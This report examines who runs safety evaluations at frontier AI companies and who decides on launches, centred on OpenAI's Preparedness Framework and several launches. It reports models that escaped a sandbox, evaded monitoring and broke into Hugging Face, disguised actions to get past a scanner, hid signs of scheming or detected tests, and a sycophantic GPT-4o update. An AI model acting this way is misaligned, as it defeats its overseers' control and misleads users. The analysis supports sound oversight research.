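# Who runs safety evaluations inside AI companies and who decides that a model is ready to launch

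## How a model reaches release, and what makes an evaluator independent

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that is among the most capable yet built. Before a company releases one, some of its staff run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold. Other staff advise on the results. Someone then decides whether to release the model to the public or to customers, delay it, or withhold it. The companies largely designed this process themselves. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

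The people who test a model for danger usually work for the company that wants to sell it. How much that matters depends on when they test the model, what they are allowed to see, and who acts on their findings.

### From training to release

The first step toward release is training, in which the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and other data, then refines it in further rounds. Many of these rounds use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. If the grader has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Engineers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training.

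Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often starts long before the public hears of the model. Its uses include writing code, running experiments and helping to train, evaluate and monitor other models, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reported that policymakers and the public lacked visibility into it.

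Final testing follows, on the checkpoint the company plans to release or one close to it. Most outside testers join at this point, typically working through an API, which lets them send the model requests and read its answers but not look around the company's systems. Meanwhile, engineers add and adjust safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filters that screen what users type, and monitoring.

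When releasing a model, a company can widen access gradually, admit only some users or keep the model on its own servers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) discusses all three options. The model also keeps changing after release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested testing a model again after any significant update, such as connecting it to web search or letting customers fine-tune it.

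### What the tests measure, and what the policies require

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. The standard worry is that it could help a novice develop a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule this out in their tests and released the models with additional safeguards.

An alignment evaluation measures how a model behaves, especially when nobody has told it to misbehave. In October 2026, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that specialises in tests for deception, examined whether Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon would act covertly or deceive people strategically without being explicitly told to pursue a goal. Argon misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors.

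A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections work. One example in Charnock and colleagues is testing whether an AI agent working inside the company can get computing power that nobody granted it.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. A threshold is the level of capability at which the policy requires stronger protections. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes two typical stages of assessment. Internal teams assess the model's capabilities and then the mitigations, and outsiders may supplement either stage.

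Charnock and colleagues collected the clauses on outside evaluation from three companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". Each company judges for itself what is appropriate or feasible. It also writes the system card (some companies say "model card"), which reports the evaluations when the model comes out.

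### Why a test of the finished model comes late

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, one of the best-known outside evaluators, compares testing models just before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Unlike a toy, a powerful model can do harm before it is released. Thieves can steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and employees can misuse it. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, and sabotage research or copy itself off the company's machines. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

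During internal testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models exploited a weakness in their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this behaviour, which arose much earlier. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator with only API access cannot check whether the company's monitors cover all the agents it runs.

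The final checkpoint can also mislead evaluators. During one stage of training of OpenAI's o3 model, according to Charnock and colleagues, the rate at which the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can also grow during training and then disappear if the model stops writing them down, so a tester who receives only the last version may find none.

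Release is still when criminals get access to a model, and METR's essay, despite its criticism, calls testing before release a likely necessary measure. The claim by Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), therefore seems too strong. The argument for early tests supports running them in addition to tests before release.

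### Five jobs between a result and a launch

A test result has no effect until people act on it, and the work involves five jobs that are easy to confuse. The first is running the test, which means setting the tasks, giving them to the model and recording what happens. The others are interpreting the result, recommending a course of action, making the decision and overseeing it. Whoever oversees the decision has at least the right to object if it breaks the company's own policy.

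Running an evaluation and interpreting its results are separate tasks, as the testing of Gemini 4 Argon showed. The rate of misbehaviour fell, but the model's reasoning also mentioned evaluation much more often, and at one point it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo Research reported the lower rate and said that its confidence in that result had dropped, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently elsewhere.

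In a hypothetical launch, a developer plans to release a model in nine days. Its biology team gives 80 volunteers with no laboratory training a planning exercise that stands in for making a dangerous pathogen. Of the 40 who can use the model, 12 pass, compared with 5 of the 40 who have only a search engine. The company's framework requires stronger protections once a model gives novices "meaningful help". With groups this small, the results are consistent with anything from no help at all to about 35 extra passes per hundred people.

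Suppose the head of product both interprets the test result and decides whether to launch. The gap falls just short of statistical significance, so she can say in good faith that the test has proved nothing, and she releases the model on schedule.

In a second version of this example, a safety lead whose career does not depend on the launch date interprets the results. He looks at the upper end of the same range and says the team has not ruled out a nearly fourfold increase in the pass rate. He recommends stricter filters on biology questions. The chief executive agrees, and the launch slips by two weeks.

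In another version, the chief executive disagrees with the safety lead because a rival has just released something similar. The board committee that oversees the decision can halt a launch, and it has read the safety lead's full memo. It restricts the model to vetted customers until the team has tested another 200 volunteers. Nobody falsifies a number in any of these versions, but if the committee had received only the chief executive's summary, it might have seen no reason to object, and the model would have gone out on schedule.

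### Seven questions to ask of every case

The invented company had the same test and written policy throughout, but who held each job and what information reached them differed. Seven questions reveal those differences at real companies.

1. Who employs and pays the evaluator? Outside evaluations typically happen when a company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An evaluator who hopes for more work has a reason to soften a finding. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership by the company and other significant business with it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would go further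 and have the companies pool their money in a common fund.

2. Who can dismiss them? A manager can fire an employee. A company can drop an outsider more quietly by not inviting them back. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." The AI Evaluator Forum's letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

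3. Who chooses the questions and the time allowed? Some testers told Axios that they now get days where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage cap. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to set their own criteria instead of validating the approaches that a company has already picked.

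4. What may they see? Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. At the low end an evaluator gets an API. At the high end, which the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, they get the systems, data and candid conversations available to the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments.

5. Who receives the findings unedited? A board that reads only management's summary depends on management's choice of what to include. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to boards and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

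6. Who controls publication? Companies have fair grounds for redaction, the removal of passages from an evaluator's report before it comes out, since a report may describe an open security hole or a trade secret. They can use the same power to hide an embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues imagine pressure to leave out a near-miss on the ground that it caused no actual harm. They also discuss exit clauses, which would let a company block the findings altogether and leave the public with only the purpose and dates of the review.

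7. Can a finding delay or stop a launch? Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Few evaluators could expect a veto. The more practical matter is whether a serious finding must go to someone who has one.

### Closeness and distance

No one kind of evaluator does well on all seven questions, because doing well on some tends to mean doing worse on others. An in-house tester works beside the people who trained the model, can read the training records, and can get a fault fixed while the model is still in training. Outsiders rarely know as much. Apollo Research, which has an incentive to promote outside testing, concedes that developers have substantially more context and expertise for investigating their own training runs than third parties can feasibly develop.

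An in-house tester's manager may also want the model to launch, and a tester who objects too often can lose their job. An outside evaluator with other sources of income is harder to pressure. It can also apply what it learns at one developer to the next, and can review secret material and publish only the conclusion, which gives the public some assurance without revealing the material to competitors. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* argues that outside evaluation also covers more ground, because lawyers, doctors and ordinary users notice flaws that a product team would miss. However, an outside evaluator may have too little access to find anything. Charnock and colleagues worry that publicly stating only that a review took place could create a false sense of security.

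The conflict is partly avoidable. Evaluators learn about a model through access to it, while most of the pressure on them comes from pay and the threat of dismissal, so a company could give access to people whose pay it does not control. Embedded evaluators follow this approach. They belong to outside organisations but work inside an AI company, as METR's have done at Anthropic. The company still controls their access, however, and people who share an office for months tend to become friends. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed. Where an organisation has too few staff to rotate, they suggest that its staff who do not work inside the company review the findings from time to time. Rotation means that each newcomer has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and a waiting period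 puts off recruits in a field with few qualified people.

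## OpenAI's rules on who tests, who advises and who decides

OpenAI first put its process for testing and launching models in writing in December 2023, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. The current version, from April 2025, keeps the same basic order. Staff test a model, a group of senior employees reviews the results and gives advice, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule him. The two versions differ in how much the board learns without asking and how much discretion the chief executive has.

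### The 2023 version

OpenAI (2023) gave the testing to a dedicated Preparedness team. The team was to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. It was to record the results on a scorecard covering four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's ability to act on its own. For each danger, the team rated the model low, medium, high or critical, once without protections and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its protections in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower.

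The team was to report every month to the Safety Advisory Group, management and the board. The Safety Advisory Group, which drew its members from across the company, assessed any case for action. Its chair then sent the case and proposed next steps to management, and copied the board. Management decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

The limits on release were less firm than they look, because they applied to scores and management made the final decision on those scores. If the group recommended raising a model's score from medium to high, the chief executive could reject that recommendation like any other.

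### From test to launch under the 2025 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It has two thresholds. A model reaches High when it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical when it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. A launch then goes through these steps:

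1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could come about, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain.
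4. The group recommends launching, testing the safeguards further, or adding protections.
5. "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects the recommendation.
6. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, oversees the decision, and the board may reverse it.

The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person he designates. He appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. OpenAI describes the members as leaders from different parts of the company and does not name them in the framework. They serve for one year, and he may reappoint them. One person therefore chooses the advisers, receives their advice and decides whether to follow it. He could also remove a member without firing them by letting their term run out.

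The framework has no special procedure for when the chief executive rejects the group's advice. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's reasoning, but the chief executive has no matching duty to answer it in writing or to tell the board that he has overruled the group. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI specifies has no power to "filibuster". There is a fair reason for such a rule, since advisers who could delay their advice indefinitely would have a veto, but this one goes well beyond setting a deadline.

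The chief executive's power to accept "any residual risks" is also in tension with OpenAI's commitment not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group assesses whether the safeguards do so, but if the chief executive disagrees, his decision stands unless the board intervenes.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | A dedicated Preparedness team | Staff, with no team named |
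| Who appoints the advisers | Management, in consultation with the board | Management |
| What reaches the board | Monthly reports, a copy of each case, and documents it need not ask for | "Visibility into processes", and whatever it requires from management |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scorecard | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted and it is "available and feasible" |
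| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | Deprioritised in favour of continuous testing |

Most of these changes leave the board more dependent on management. The 2025 version also added rules that let any employee report a suspected breach of the policy and ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though very sensitive information may be limited. It also extended the policy to some systems that OpenAI uses only internally. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought this version much better than its predecessor on the risk that a model misbehaves inside the company. He objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

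### When a rival releases something dangerous

The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

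The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does less good once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. If a rival's model will explain how to break into a power station, strict filters on ChatGPT mostly hinder the people who defend power stations. But every developer can reason this way. OpenAI must keep stronger protections than the rival, but the clause sets no minimum, so if the rival has almost none, OpenAI needs only slightly more. OpenAI itself also confirms what the rival did and estimates the effect of its own response.

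OpenAI can also reach a similar result less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. Those three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

### Is there a later version?

OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026, although it has been promising one since August.

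In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion to the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes. It does not change the launch procedure and refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

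OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, promised to "evolve" the framework. This followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the framework needed revising partly because OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had nobody monitoring it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed there. OpenAI made that judgement under the existing framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" to codify its newer practices.

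This is later than OpenAI had planned. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The framework's guideline for a model at that level was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training in August and described new monitoring and isolation requirements, so it could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards. But it worked out those requirements after it had the model, and set them out in blog posts. Outsiders cannot easily tell which of them OpenAI would treat as binding at the next launch.

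### The board's Safety and Security Committee

The board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, who therefore helped oversee his own launch decisions. He left the committee in September 2024, after it had completed a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it then became an independent committee led by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

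OpenAI gave the committee, together with the full board, the authority to delay a release until management had dealt with safety concerns. Management briefs the committee on the evaluations for major releases. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams, which gives the directors a way to hear about a problem that a briefing has played down.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had been examining the plan. The committee remains part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the launch. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the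 company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns.

On paper, these terms are the strongest part of the decision process, because Altman can approve a new Preparedness Framework but cannot quietly drop a commitment his company made to two state officials.

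Very little is known about how the committee has used its power. It reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024. In late 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. OpenAI canceled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained why, and the committee's part in the decision is unclear. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the decision as "seemingly unilateral" on OpenAI's part and argued that a private company should not be making it.

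A committee can influence launches without blocking any, because managers who expect hard questions may fix problems beforehand. Outsiders, though, cannot tell such a committee from one that always agrees. Some staff treat it as a place to take a complaint. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. They then addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee, as well as to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

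### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's denial. According to the newspaper, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

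An OpenAI spokesperson replied on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its story. OpenAI says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain.

Both sides describe senior people who each answer for one subject, but they disagree about whether those people and their staff still form a team. OpenAI's reply, as Constantin quoted it, doesn't mention a head of preparedness, although the *Frontier Governance Framework* had listed a Head of Preparedness and a Head of Safety Systems as separate posts three months earlier. It is unclear what happened to the Head of Preparedness post or which executive Jain reports to.

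If the Financial Times is right, the main loss is that no single team sees all the results together. Someone who sees only one result could underestimate the danger of a model that is moderately good at both hacking and AI research. The people responsible for each subject would also answer to managers with other priorities, perhaps including the launch date. But they may work more closely with the people training the model, and the Safety Advisory Group could still put the results together.

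OpenAI's version is more reassuring about this because Jain can combine the results before they reach the group. But Jain runs safety systems, the part of the company that builds protections, and now also oversees the people who determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need them. A finding of High creates work for her department and may expose gaps in what it has built. She may well welcome such findings, but a separate head of preparedness would have had less reason to hesitate.

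The reorganisation does not seem to have broken any rule, since the 2025 framework never mentions a Preparedness team. In both accounts, the evaluators work for a company whose chief executive makes the final decision. The dispute is mostly about whether a worrying result would reach him and the board in full.

### How things stood in November 2026

OpenAI's latest official description of the process, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to each next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. This partly answers the complaint that companies test too late. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI checks whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors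 can catch it when it does not. Before public release, OpenAI tests the model further and reviews the alerts from its internal use.

Staff on call have also gained some power to stop work. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. EconoTimes reported that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

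These measures make it easier to stop an experiment but do less to establish who can stop a launch, and EconoTimes does not identify who passes or fails a model at each review. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) quoted two executives from OpenAI's press briefing on the August rules, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research. "We have put in place requirements and expectations for safe development," Glaese told reporters. So it seems likely that the people who run the research also help set its safety requirements.

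### The seven questions

1. Who employs and pays the evaluators? OpenAI does, and the members of the Safety Advisory Group are its employees too. In November 2026 it also announced assessments by four outside organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

2. Who can dismiss them? Management can dismiss the testers and replace the advisers. The directors on the Safety and Security Committee are better protected, because they belong to the foundation's board and the chief executive cannot remove them on his own.

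3. Who chooses the questions and the time allowed? The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, which are the descriptions of how a disaster could happen, and OpenAI fixes in advance the test scores that count as a warning. That makes it harder to move the goalposts afterwards, though the group may still overrule the scores on its reading of all the evidence. The framework guarantees no minimum time for testing. Two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which carried a New York Times investigation. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on schedule.

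4. What may they see? Here in-house testers do well. The framework calls for testing with the most capable settings and on a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, so that its safety training does not hide what it can do.

5. Who receives the findings unedited? The Safety Advisory Group gets the full Capabilities Report. The board's committee can demand any report it wants, but it has to know that there is something to ask for.

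6. Who controls publication? OpenAI does. It undertakes to publish its test results and its reasons for major launches, and may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Employees can propose that the company disclose an incident. If others disagree, the dispute goes to the Safety Advisory Group, so the chief executive's appointees consider whether to publish something that may embarrass him.

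7. Can a finding delay or stop a launch? Yes, if it persuades the chief executive, or if the board or its committee intervenes. The testers and the Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. Nothing in the framework obliges anyone to tell the committee when the chief executive has rejected the group's advice, which is when its power to halt a release would matter most.

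## Three OpenAI launches and what decided them

OpenAI's rules give the chief executive the final decision on a launch, but it is unclear from the rules alone how much a tester's concerns affect that decision when a release date is close. Some critics believe that commercial timing decides the outcome. However, in September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model that its own researchers were worried about, which suggests that safety staff can now stop a launch. The evidence for both views comes mainly from that case and two earlier ones, the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and an update to that model in April 2025.

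### The Deployment Safety Board

Before OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, the Deployment Safety Board reviewed its new models ahead of release. This was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor at the time, and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. People have since disputed whether the Deployment Safety Board reviewed GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

GPT-4 reached users in India without the safety board's approval, according to critics. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* listed that deployment among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly fire Sam Altman in 2023.

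Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in a video deposition played in court in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She said Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for a new model to go to the safety board. The New Yorker identified that model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026).

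What happened to the model is less clear. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety* reported that Murati sent it to the safety board anyway, but another account says it skipped the review.

Murati's testimony is good evidence that the two men told her different things, but weaker evidence of why, since Altman could have misunderstood his lawyers. She was also not a neutral witness. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported her saying that Altman had "undermined" her. But if she is right, the review nearly failed before any testing began, because she first heard from the chief executive, not the lawyers, that the model was exempt.

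### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, then five months old. The company's leaders set a May launch date. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week, and that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry. The newspaper relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process."

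A representative of the Preparedness team gave the newspaper a milder account. In the weeks before the launch, the team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it could start as soon as it had the model. He thought a week was enough to complete the tests, though he conceded it was "not the best way to do it".

In April, he had also agreed on a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

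This was a sensible precaution, and a bad result would have had consequences, but the plan was meant to keep the launch going. The testers could change which version went out, but probably not when. The plan also depended on somebody recognising an alarming result in time, and the team had separately warned that the Safety Advisory Group would have little time to analyse the results. Rehearsing before a model arrives can help testers work faster, but the group still has to wait for the results before it can analyse them.

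OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. OpenAI has also said that more than 70 outside experts helped assess GPT-4o through red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. The company used the findings to build tests for weaknesses in earlier versions of the model, so the final week was only part of the testing.

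OpenAI launched GPT-4o, so it must have judged that the model scored within the framework's limit for release. Many employees had expected it to pass. The Post's sources objected that OpenAI had treated the new procedure as an afterthought, but they did not allege that anyone had falsified a result.

Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on risks from far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet release dates. He left before GPT-4o, so his account makes it harder to dismiss that one week as an exception.

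### The flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI's next well-documented mistake was an update to GPT-4o that it rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The mistake does not seem to have involved a deadline. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

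OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the episode in unusual detail. OpenAI trains such updates partly through reinforcement learning, combining several signals of what counts as a good answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

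OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could do with the model.
- In a trial called an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.
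- Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model, which staff informally called "vibe checks". Some said that it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

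OpenAI had to weigh encouraging numbers against the unease of a few testers. It launched because users in the trial had liked the model, and later called the decision "the wrong call". In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that "we" had decided, without naming anyone or saying how long the testing lasted.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault, which was pleasing users too much, because OpenAI judged the trial by ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI had also just trained the model on ratings, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial whether or not its advice had improved. The designers were judging something other than user approval, so their vague remark deserved more weight than it got.

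Waiting a few more days would have done OpenAI little harm, because the company had expected the change to be so subtle that it did not plan to announce it. In that time, someone could have asked the testers what exactly felt wrong. The case for waiting is easier to see afterwards, though, and if a few testers find something slightly off in most updates, a company that always waited for them would release very little.

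By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could see that the updated model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI also promised to treat deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

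### The model that OpenAI paused inside the company

A longer test period might not have caught the flattery, because nobody was measuring it. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026 with a model it had not yet released, which could work by itself for very long periods. In May, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused employees' access to the model because of behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

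When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, they usually gave up, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. It once posted results on a public site after staff had told it to share them only inside the company, and another time it disguised its actions to get past an automated scanner. Many of OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, so a plan that nobody would have approved as a whole could get through step by step.

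During the pause, staff turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When they then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account.

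The staff had designed the safeguards around incidents like the ones they replayed in that trial, so it gives little idea of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of incidents. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention since access resumed. But the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month, so this reassurance did not apply to everything the company was running.

OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so a company should start with limited, monitored use and be ready to pause. That reasoning seems right for use by a small group of employees, but it is a weaker argument for releasing a model widely and fixing it later, as OpenAI had to do with the flattering update. Pausing internal use is also easier than stopping a launch, because no customers are waiting for the model and there is no announcement to cancel. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause.

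### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 after delaying it because of its hacking ability (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls it the company's most aligned model. The Hugging Face break-in had prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when tested without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

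OpenAI planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to power ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

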